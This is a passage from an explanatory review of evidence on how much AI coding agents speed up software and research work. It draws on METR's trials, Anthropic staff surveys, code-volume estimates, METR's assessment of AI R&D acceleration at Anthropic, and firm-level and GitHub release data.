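TFD (2026), an independent analyst, used METR's published data to look for signs of this. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reports that AI reduced task time by 6% across the whole sample. TFD then separated out the tasks on which developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour. AI reduced task time by 12% on these tasks and by 5% on the others.

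We would expect this if developers can tell where AI helps, but the evidence is weak. TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it gave a larger difference, and did not calculate how uncertain the two figures are. The threshold also mixes expected benefit with task length, since an hour may be half of a two-hour task or a tenth of a ten-hour one.

TFD also let the effect of AI vary between developers. In that model, the average saving was 7%, and the developer who benefited most saved 25%. To see how much the missing data might matter, TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the most favorable part of the sample. The calculation has three steps:

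1. Add the 7-point gap between the two kinds of task to the average saving, and take the midpoint between this and the original figure. The result is about 10%.
2. Do the same with the fastest developer's 25%, which gives nearly 30%.
3. Average the two results to get about 20%.

TFD presents this as a rough exploration that leans toward large savings, not as a best guess. It is not an upper limit either, because the developers who refused to take part may have gained far more than anyone who agreed.

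The share of work missing from the trial sets an upper limit on how much time AI could save overall. Suppose half of all the work, measured by the hours it would take without AI, is missing, and AI saves 6% of the time on the other half. Even if AI reduced the missing work to no time at all, the overall saving would be 53%, or slightly more than double speed. If a third of the work is missing, the limit is 37%. METR thinks that selection affects only a minority of developers and tasks, so the 37% limit may be closer to the truth for the people it tried to recruit. The median worker in the survey by METR (2026) reported triple speed, which would exceed both limits, although the survey covered other kinds of workers and somewhat later tools.

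### The reports from December 2025

Meanwhile, well-known programmers were reporting that coding agents had suddenly improved. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, had called the hype about agents "exaggerated" in October 2025. In late January 2026, he wrote that they had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" around December. According to *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened*, a blog post that quotes him, he wrote 80% of his code by hand in November and had agents write 80% of it in December. He considered this the biggest change to how he coded in two decades. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also reported "a step function improvement" since December.

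Karpathy's account is better evidence than most anecdotes. He had been publicly skeptical three months earlier, and he described a change in his everyday work rather than one impressive result. The share of his code that agents write is also easier for him to judge than the time they save. But his account is only one expert's experience, and a programmer can have an agent write most of the code without finishing any sooner. Brockman's statement is weaker evidence because his company sells a coding agent.

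The blog post also mentions that the payments company Stripe reportedly ships over 1,000 AI-generated pull requests (proposed code changes) a week. The count comes from real use, but readers would need counts from earlier months to see whether there was a jump in December, and Stripe's total number of pull requests to see how much of the work agents were doing.

Benchmarks from those months show fast progress but no clear jump. Newsroom America reports that METR's original time-horizon plot showed the length of tasks that the best models can complete doubling every four months. The horizon was about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest model in METR's first trial. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later, in late November 2025, had a horizon of nearly five hours, almost exactly what that doubling rate predicts.

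Claude Opus 4.6 followed in early February 2026. The trend predicted a horizon of about seven and a half hours, and the estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66. That interval easily includes the prediction, so we cannot tell from the benchmark whether progress had sped up. All of these horizons may also be too low, because ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts at the tasks raises them by 28% to 47%.

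In practice, people were not leaving agents alone for anything like five hours. Anthropic's data, quoted in Ftrain, show that only one in a thousand Claude Code turns lasted longer than about 42 minutes, where a turn is the work an agent does before it stops or the user interrupts. Anthropic warns against comparing this directly with the five-hour horizon, which measures how long a task would take a person, not how long the model runs. Users also interrupt agents, and agents pause to ask questions, neither of which happens in METR's tests.

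A steady improvement in models can still cause a sudden change in how people work. In the earlier example, a task takes an hour by hand, or half an hour with AI if the answer is good. With a 45% success rate, using the agent takes 63 minutes on average, so a sensible user writes the code themselves. With a 55% success rate, it takes 57 minutes, so the same user hands over every such task, but saves only three minutes on each. Karpathy's switch from 20% to 80% could therefore be a response to a fairly small improvement, and we can't tell from it how much time he saved.

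Evidence from later in 2026 fits this explanation. On 12 June, a US export-control order cut off Claude Fable 5, and developers who used it in Claude Code had to switch to an older model, mostly Opus 4.8, until 1 July. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article about a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard, reports that the amount of work they merged into their projects barely changed. It also reports that five model upgrades in 2026 had no reliable effect on merged work, while starting to use a coding agent had a much larger one. The data are observational, and people who take up agents may differ from those who don't. Still, the results suggest that the programmers who noticed a leap in December may have been noticing the effect of starting to rely on agents more than an improvement in the models.

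The December reports don't contradict METR's second trial. Developers began submitting tasks in August 2025, so many of them probably predate the change Karpathy described.

### One task, two models

In its February post, METR listed several ways to replace the failing design. One was to assign developers, rather than tasks, to work with or without AI. Nobody could then hold back particular tasks, but even fewer people would agree to take part if they might have to give up AI completely. The results would also be less precise, because developers differ so much. Another option was to have every participant do the same task.

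METR tried a version of this in a pilot, published on 30 November 2026 as *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*. All participants had the same task, to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Such a script trains an existing AI model further on new data. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

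The design avoids most of the problems with the second trial. All participants have AI, so the keenest AI users have no reason to refuse to take part, and METR chooses the task, so nobody can withhold one. Only active human time counts, which excludes the minutes when an agent is running and the person is doing something else. Because the speed of the script can be measured, researchers don't have to argue about whether one group's work was better.

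But the pilot does not measure how much faster people work with AI than without it. The 1.8 figure compares two models, so Opus 4.6 could have tripled people's speed on this task or slowed them down. To find the total effect, someone would still have to do the task without AI, or METR would have to build a chain of comparisons back to a model that made no difference.

The pilot also covers only one task, and that task suits AI. A computer can measure how fast a script runs, so an agent can test one idea after another. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards models for successful results, has produced large gains in work that can be checked automatically, but is harder to apply when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. Because the task is fixed, the pilot also cannot show how people would divide their time in a normal week, so its figure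 leaves out any task substitution.

Being 1.8 times as fast doesn't mean achieving 1.8 times as much. Suppose the easy improvements come first, so that each doubling of working time cuts the script's running time by another 10%. If the Fable 5 group kept working for the full eight hours, their script would run in only about 9% less time than the other group's. The extra speed is more valuable to someone who wants to reach a certain result and move on than to someone who needs the best possible script.

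The merged-work data from June give a very different impression of Fable 5, but the two studies are hard to compare. Developers who lost the model fell back mostly on Opus 4.8, which is newer than the Opus 4.6 in METR's pilot. How much work gets merged also depends on how quickly colleagues review it and which tasks people choose, and a faster model may not change either.

*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, another LessWrong post, proposes repeating a fixed-task test for every new model. Experts would first estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. Writing a basic JavaScript interpreter, for example, might have taken a programmer 80 hours in 2022. Engineers would then do the tasks with the latest model. A round of 50 tasks, each taking about an hour, would cost roughly $10,000, and perhaps ten times as much with specialists in fields such as cybersecurity. Nobody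 would have to work without AI, but the measured speedup would depend on the experts' estimates. If those were all twice the true times, every speedup would be twice too large, but the relative change from one model to the next would still be right.

These sources should be judged against how long experienced developers needed for real tasks with and without late-2025 agents, but no trial has measured this without serious selection bias. The second trial came closest. It estimated that agents saved new recruits 4% of their time and returning developers 18%, and these figures are probably minimums. Benchmarks indicated steady, rapid improvement but did not measure time saved. Karpathy's January post suggested that agents could now write most of an expert's code. None of the three established how much time AI saved, but the later finding that adopting an agent increases merged work supports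 the direction of all three. Karpathy's post was closer to that finding than the trial, whose intervals still allowed for a slowdown.

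## How much faster Anthropic's staff work

METR's trials covered open-source developers. Anthropic's staff can use its strongest models before the public can, and in October 2026 they estimated that AI made them about 12 times as fast. No published trial has tested that figure. The other evidence comes from earlier staff surveys, a count of the code they write, a calculation based on that count, and METR's assessment of the company.

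These sources measure different things. The surveys record how much more people think they get done, the count records how much code the company accepts, and the calculation estimates how much more useful research each person produces. METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models are improving, which also depends on the company's computing power and on the number and skill of its staff.

### What the staff reported

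Anthropic's surveys have been small. METR lists a 2025 survey of 132 people and a poll of 130 people on Slack, a workplace chat service. Anthropic published the Slack poll in the system card (a document on a model's abilities and risks) for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The surveys in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each. In a sample of 18, the 95% interval for the median runs from the fifth-lowest answer to the fifth-highest, so replacing a few respondents could change the result a lot.

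The gains that Anthropic staff reported rose from 2x to 12x, but this is not a reliable trend because the polls asked different people in different ways. *wunan's shortform*, on LessWrong, reproduces the researcher Hjalmar Wijk's summary of the Opus 4.5 survey, in which heavy users reported a median gain of 2x and a mean of more than 3x. The METR researcher Thomas Kwa gives the median for March 2026 as 4x. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the 12x figure is an average from informal Slack polls about Anthropic's most capable internal model. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

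Many outsiders doubted the figures. Wijk suspected that the Opus 4.5 answers were inflated, and wunan did not believe them because the developers in METR's first trial had overestimated their gains by about 40 percentage points. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a blog post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, explains that 4x, taken literally, means Anthropic would do equally well if it lost all AI assistance but every technical employee could fit four hours of work, including meetings, thinking and writing, into each hour. The post calls this "4x serial labor acceleration" and says it is very unlikely.

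METR (2026) criticized another staff survey when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had used the survey to help argue that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

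### Why speed and value differ

The median respondent to METR's survey of 349 technical workers reported working three times as fast with AI, but when METR asked how much AI increased the value of their work, the median was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the wording. One version asked how many months it would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

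In an example with invented numbers, a researcher has ten promising ideas for experiments each month and many weaker ones, each worth a quarter as much. Without AI, they have time to test only the ten promising ideas. With AI, they can run 30 experiments a month, so they also test 20 of the weaker ideas. Those 30 experiments would have taken three months without AI, so the speedup is 3x. But the 20 weaker ideas are worth only as much as five promising ones, so the month's work is worth 1.5 times as much as before. The researcher could have produced the same value without AI in a month and a half.

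Speed can also understate value. AI may make possible a valuable project that nobody would have attempted by hand, and a count of hours saved on ordinary tasks would miss it. But METR expects speed to overstate value in most cases because of task substitution. It guesses that this also inflates Anthropic's survey results, if staff estimate how long everything they now do would have taken without AI.

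Even the value figures may be too high. METR looked closely at the seven respondents who claimed a gain of 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described AI abilities that METR found hard to believe, and another two gave too little information to judge. The seventh seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value.

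METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have adjusted their answers toward the truth because they knew about the first trial, or they may have overreacted to it. They may also do different work, or have fewer chances to switch to tasks that suit AI. METR weakly favors the first explanation.

Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. Around that time, AI was slowing down the developers in METR's first trial by 19%. The trial involved different people and measured speed, not value, so it doesn't prove the survey wrong, but it is a reason not to treat the respondents' 2x estimate for March 2026 as a measurement.

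### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, a figure that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. Output per person was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code itself instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. By Kwa's account, it was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

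Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. It also says it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code* points out that Anthropic's figures are unaudited and that the company published them days after filing to go public.

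A per-person average can also rise because the people change. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that junior jobs made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. More experienced staff might write more code even without better tools. But Wilmers and colleagues also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so a change in staff probably doesn't explain most of the increase. However, employees may have adopted the tools just when they had a lot of work to do.

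Wilmers and colleagues also found that human attention had become the bottleneck, so more output may not mean much more progress. By August 2026, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and even non-technical employees would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced.

### From code to research

Kwa tried to work out how much more research an Anthropic researcher produces if they write eight times as much code. The calculation starts with a standard economic formula for output that needs two inputs:

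Y = C^β × N^(1 − β)

Y is the value of the research, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of everything else (such as thinking, writing and discussion), and β is the share of time that researchers spent on code before AI. Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the median of the values that colleagues found reasonable, and assumes that AI doesn't help with the other half of the work.

Suppose C and N are both 1 before AI, so Y is also 1. If C rises to 8 and N stays at 1, research output becomes 8^0.5 × 1^0.5, or about 2.83. The formula has diminishing returns, because each doubling of code multiplies research output by only about 1.41. If researchers had spent just 30% of their time on code, the gain would be 8^0.3, or about 1.9x.

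The formula also makes an assumption about how well code can replace other work. Extra code might be nearly useless without more thinking, or it might replace some of the thinking. Kwa repeated the calculation with a more general formula that covers both possibilities. In the table, substitutability is low when researchers need code and other work together, and high when one can replace the other. The original formula has a substitutability of 1.

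| Substitutability | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The gain hardly changes because every row assumes researchers produce eight times as much code. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time on it, so they can reach 8x only if AI makes coding extremely fast, which frees many hours for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on it, and a smaller speedup is enough.

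AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. When Kwa allowed for this, the gain fell to between 2.3x and 2.7x.

### What would shrink the gain

Kwa gives three plausible reasons why the true gain could be much smaller. The first is that AI may write longer code to do the same job. In METR's first trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and their finished changes added about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it. If this is also true at Anthropic, the 8x is really about 4.4x, and the research gain falls to 2.1x. The 95% interval for the 1.83 figure is 1.22 to 2.57, which gives a research gain of 1.8x to 2.6x.

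The second is that much of the new code may be barely useful. People at METR now build things nobody would have made by hand, such as a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks. The third is that researchers may write code because writing it with AI is fun. The table below applies Kwa's simple formula to all three. The 1.83 comes from the trial, but the sizes of the other two effects are invented.

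| Assumption | Useful code | Other work | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| All code is as useful as before | 8 | 1 | 2.8x |
| AI code is 1.83 times as long | 4.4 | 1 | 2.1x |
| Half of the code is worth a tenth as much | 4.4 | 1 | 2.1x |
| Coding takes 70% of the time instead of 50%, for fun | 8 | 0.6 | 2.2x |
| AI code is longer and half of it is worth a tenth as much | 2.4 | 1 | 1.6x |
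| All three | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.2x |

In the fun row, the company still counts eight times as much code, but researchers have only 30% of their time left for other work instead of 50%. Other work therefore falls to 0.6 of its old level, and research output is the square root of 8 × 0.6.

No single effect of this size brings the gain below 2x, but together they nearly eliminate it. Kwa thinks such large combined effects are unlikely. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, and the company's newer models don't seem much wordier than its older ones, so longer code can't explain most of the rise from 2.5x to 8x. Barely useful code must also be worth something if people choose their tasks sensibly. If a job would take 25 hours by hand but takes one hour with AI, a sensible researcher does it only if it is worth at least an hour of ordinary work. This argument fails if people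 do the job because they enjoy it.

If AI also speeds up work other than coding by 30%, the simple formula gives 3.2x instead of 2.8x. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x from coding agents alone, but other METR staff disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. Anthropic could settle part of the dispute by measuring how its researchers divide their time and how much shorter its AI-written code could be.

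### METR's assessment from inside the company

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, but did not try the unreleased models. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR, which is funded by donations, free use of its models but did not pay it.

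Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the same scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well.

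The estimate fell to 1.4x when other companies' models were included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors', and including the competitors could hide part of a real acceleration.

One or two models can also make a trend look steeper than it is. A reader's comment on *Over eight months of progress in two*, a LessWrong post, quotes figures from Anthropic in which the index had been rising by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model released later, was only one point above it. It was hard to tell from these two models whether progress had sped up lastingly or jumped once. Brinsa reports that the unreleased models METR learned about in the autumn made a lasting change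 more likely.

METR also estimated how much of the acceleration came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Hiring and other factors probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. By October 2026, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. One employee said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas.

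Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even readers who saw all of it might not agree on a number.

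### Anthropic's reading and its critics

Anthropic's estimates have been lower than its staff's. In April 2026, the month after the median employee reported 4x, the Mythos Preview system card said AI was well short of doubling the pace of progress and was speeding up engineering more than research judgment. Benzinga (2026) reports that in August the company still thought AI had not doubled the pace of its research, but was less confident because models were starting to score too well on its most concrete tests for those tests to show improvement.

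The private version of the August report, which METR read, was less reassuring. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2x. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2x. METR calculated 1.97x from one of its indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

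The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much, if AI is the likely cause of the increase. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment. Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it might "imminently" reach the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had crossed the policy's early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

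Wijk and Redwood Research doubted that Anthropic's staff had gained as much as they reported, while Cotra thinks the company is understating how much its research has sped up. In reply to METR's assessment, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say by exactly how much.

### Putting the figures on one scale

Staff can be several times as productive while the company's research only doubles in speed. Experiments also need computing power, and ten quickly written experiments may still have to wait for the same chips. Kwa uses a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is (staff gain)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45. If computing power stays the same, a staff gain of 2.83x makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes a staff gain of about 3.5x.

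The table applies this formula to the estimates of staff gains. The last two rows are already estimates of pace.

| Source | Period | What it estimates | Figure | Pace of research or model improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff survey, median | March 2026 | Respondents' own output | 4x | 2.1x |
| Kwa's simple formula | April to June 2026 | Research per person | 2.8x | 1.8x |
| Staff Slack polls, average | October 2026 | Respondents' own speed | 12x | 3.9x |
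| Anthropic's private report | August 2026 | Pace of research, due to AI | Just below 2x | Just below 2x |
| METR's assessment | October 2026 | Pace of model improvement, all causes | About 2x | About 2x |

If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration METR found, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8x. That matches the figure from Kwa's formula, but the match is partly a coincidence, because Kwa compares 2026 with years when AI wrote little code, while METR compares 2026 with a period when AI was already helping.

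Nobody has measured how much less Anthropic's staff would achieve without AI, so the best available comparison for the estimates is the pace of model improvement in METR's assessment. Anthropic's August estimate of just below 2x came nearest, although METR had to rely on the company's own data. Kwa's calculation from code volume was close. The March survey was also fairly close after conversion to a pace of model improvement, but only if 4x meant four times as much useful research, and many respondents may have been thinking of speed. The October polls were much too high. If AI caused all of the acceleration, METR's plausible range of 1.3x to 3x corresponds to a staff gain of between 1.6x and 7.4x, which includes the 4x but not the 12x.

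## Coding logs and the software that was released

Anthropic's count of its staff's code is one kind of usage log. Researchers have also used logs to estimate how much time AI saves on each task and find out how much of the extra code ends up in finished software. Estimates of time saved go as high as 13x, but the largest measured increase in software releases is about 30%.

### From a transcript to an estimate of time saved

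A transcript of a coding session contains the user's messages, the agent's actions and the code, but not how long the same work would have taken by hand. In METR's study of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from January 2026, the researcher Amy Deng used an AI judge to estimate this. OpenAI's GPT-4o shortened each transcript by summarizing the agent's actions but left the code changes intact. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the same successful work. Its instructions excluded time for requests that the user rejected or abandoned, for setting up agents, and for trivial bugs that the agent had introduced.

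Deng measured time with AI from the times of the user's messages, counting every ten-minute window in which the user typed at least one. Each window counted only once, even if the user wrote to several agents.

Suppose a programmer writes to one agent at 9:02, 9:08 and 9:33, and to another at 9:05 and 9:14. The messages fall into three ten-minute windows, so the time with AI is 30 minutes. If the judge estimates that the two jobs would have taken 90 and 60 minutes by hand, the time savings factor is 150 divided by 30, or 5x. But if the programmer then read the new code for half an hour without sending any messages, the work took an hour and the true factor is 2.5x.

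The seven staff members had time-savings factors between about 1.5x and 13x. The person with the highest factor ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. Running several agents may save more time, or it may just make less valuable work easier to take on.

Deng checked the judge against 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated the time for 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated eight more from the finished work. On average, the judge was within a factor of two or three of the human estimate, and the correlation was 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. Deng considers this accurate enough to tell 1x from 10x or 100x, but not to give a precise figure. Nobody did the tasks by hand and timed them, so the check only compares one estimate with another.

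### Why the factor is an upper bound

Deng calls the factor a "soft upper bound" on how much more productive each person was. The judge gave longer times than the humans in most of the 34 cases. It tends to treat a session as successful if the user leaves without complaining, and because it reads each transcript separately, it can count a job twice when someone restarts it in a new session. Staff also mostly work in their specialties, so they would need less time than a typical experienced engineer.

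Several staff members estimated their own speedup for a few days, and all their estimates were below the judge's figure. Developers in METR's first trial greatly overestimated their own speedup, so a method that gives higher figures than self-reports probably overstates the speedup.

Task substitution also inflates the factor. In the part of the check that used finished work, the staff member would not have made about 3.5 of the eight code changes without AI. Those changes accounted for 47% of the estimated time to do the work by hand. If they were worth nothing, a factor of 4x would fall to about 2.1x.

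The transcripts also leave out the rest of the working day. If a researcher spends four hours coding at 4x and four hours in meetings, the day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI instead of eight, so the overall gain is 2.5x. The bound is "soft" because someone who saved even more time on other work, for example by using a chatbot, could exceed it. Deng thinks this is unlikely for these seven people.

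### Estimates from conversations and from merged code

Deng took the definition of the time savings factor from Anthropic, which had analyzed 100,000 Claude.ai conversations by having a model estimate how long each task would take with and without AI. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Real-World Data Shows Claude Boosting Productivity, Anthropic Says* reports that the tasks would take a person about 90 minutes and that Claude made them about 80% faster. If that means 80% less time, they took about 18 minutes with Claude, a time savings factor of about 5. Anthropic calculated that similar gains across the US economy could raise annual productivity growth by up to 1.8 percentage points.

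These conversations cover much more than programming, but they don't show what users did afterward. Someone might copy a report out of Claude in ten minutes and spend an hour correcting it. Anthropic acknowledges that the model knows little about users' expertise or how they work. It also tested the model on software tasks with recorded durations. According to METR, the correlation between estimated and actual durations was at most 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 0.67 for human estimators. This test was harder than Deng's, so the result doesn't show that Anthropic's judge was worse.

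Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, applied a similar method to finished code. It studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had three AI models estimate how long each merged pull request would have taken by hand. The sample includes code that people wrote themselves, so it isn't limited to tasks that someone chose to give to AI.

In the second quarter of 2026, contributors produced code that would have taken at least 24 hours by hand on 8% of their working days. The share was 2% a year earlier, though that was only two days out of 101, and about 1% in the second half of 2025. The increase came in early 2026, which fits programmers' reports that agents had improved in December.

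Days that show 24 hours of work don't prove that AI helped, even though nobody could do that much by hand in a day. Epoch AI inferred the working days from the dates of commits, which are saved sets of code changes. If an engineer worked on something for four days and committed it all on the last one, the data would show four days' work in a day. The three models ranked pull requests by size similarly, but for the typical one, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Like Deng, Epoch AI treats its figures as an upper bound because of task substitution.

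### Completed work at 718 firms

Logs can also show what happened to code after someone wrote it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) draws on data from 718 firms that use software from the company Jellyfish to track their engineers' work. The data cover about 300 million events between January 2021 and March 2026, including code changes, meetings and completed tasks.

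Firms adopted AI at different times, partly because legal approval, security checks and pilot projects took longer at some than at others. Chen and Stratton used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares the change at firms that had adopted AI with the change over the same period at firms that had not. If an adopter completes 18% more work than a year earlier, while firms still waiting for approval complete 10% more, the estimated effect of AI is 8 percentage points. This estimate is wrong if the adopter would have grown faster anyway, for example because it bought AI tools as part of an expansion.

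Coding agents increased lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Older AI assistants, which suggest code or answer questions, had smaller effects, of 12%, 9% and 5%, and only the effect on commits was statistically significant.

Chen and Stratton measured completed work in Jira, a program in which teams list their tasks. They counted resolved issues, which are individual tasks normally marked as resolved once the code is in use, and completed epics, which are whole projects or features. Neither count rose significantly after firms adopted agents. The estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%, but not one of 5% or 10%.

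Issues might have become larger, which would hide a real increase in output. To check, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average predicted time. Firms might also have used the time saved to manage with fewer people. Total employment did not fall by more than 2.9%, but the estimate for engineers is less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%.

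Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to code review, in which colleagues check a change before it becomes part of the product. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes. If reviewers were already busy, faster coding mainly makes the review queue longer.

Jellyfish suggested other explanations in a post about an earlier version of the paper. Engineers may spend the time they save on testing or on fixing old problems, and firms may be using AI mostly for low-risk work. Those benefits would not increase the number of finished features, or might do so only later.

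### From lines of code to releases on GitHub

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year may have been using AI privately. People often try new tools when they are busy, so the matched developer also had to have made a pull request on the corresponding day.

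The table shows how much each activity had increased 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Activity | Autocomplete (2022) | Agents that work alongside the developer (2025) | Agents that work alone (2025) | Sum, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,630% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
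| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

A release is a packaged version of a program that other people can install. The paper's main results are the sums in the last column: 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. They combine effects measured on different groups, because the autocomplete users started in 2022 and the agent users in 2025. Claude Code users alone had similar increases, with 199% more commits, 49% more projects and 29% more releases. Among all developers who started using agents in 2025, the measured increase in releases was 20%.

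That 20% could be too low. Demirer and colleagues measured percentage changes, so they had to leave out anyone who had published no releases in the weeks before adoption. If AI helped someone publish their first program, the estimate does not include it.

The estimate could also be too high, because the comparison group comes from a year earlier and anything else that increased activity in 2025 counts as an effect of AI. To see how large such errors might be, Demirer and colleagues applied the method to Docker, a software packaging tool unrelated to AI. Developers who adopted it made 23% more commits in the long run. Docker may have caused some of that increase, but even if all of it were error, it would explain only about a fifth of the 109% estimated for agents.

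### Why most of the gain disappears

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which people have to do something at every stage. Someone has to assemble code into a working change, check it and decide when to release it. AI that only writes code faster does nothing for those later steps. If G is the factor by which output rises at one stage and A is the factor at the stage before, their formula is

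G = (0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The exponents come from an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which is the same quantity as the substitutability in Kwa's calculation. A value so far below 1 means that extra code is a poor substitute for human work.

Autocomplete increased lines of code by 228%, so A is 3.28. The formula gives G = 1.54, or 54% more files changed, and the measured increase was 51%. Using 1.54 as the new A gives 30% more commits. Repeating this step three more times gives 9% more releases, and the measured increase was 10%. The fit is good partly because Demirer and colleagues chose the two parameters to match these data.

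The formula also implies that if AI could write unlimited code instantly but did nothing else, releases would rise by only 9.5%. Agents raised releases by more than that because they also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. The formula therefore doesn't set a permanent limit, and the gap should narrow if AI takes over more of the checking.

Even software that is released may get few users. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 a month by April 2026, and new releases also increased in Google's Android and Chrome stores. But total use of the new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings for iPhone apps and downloads for the others, did not rise in any of these stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

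Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps mostly reach nobody, which is probably true of most but not all of them. Suppose 100 apps used to appear each month and 21 got ten ratings. If 200 now appear and 14% get ten ratings, 28 do, an increase of a third. Apps also compete for the same users' time, so a better app may replace an older one without increasing total use. The data cover only public code and app stores, so they exclude software that companies build for themselves.

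### What happened to review at one company

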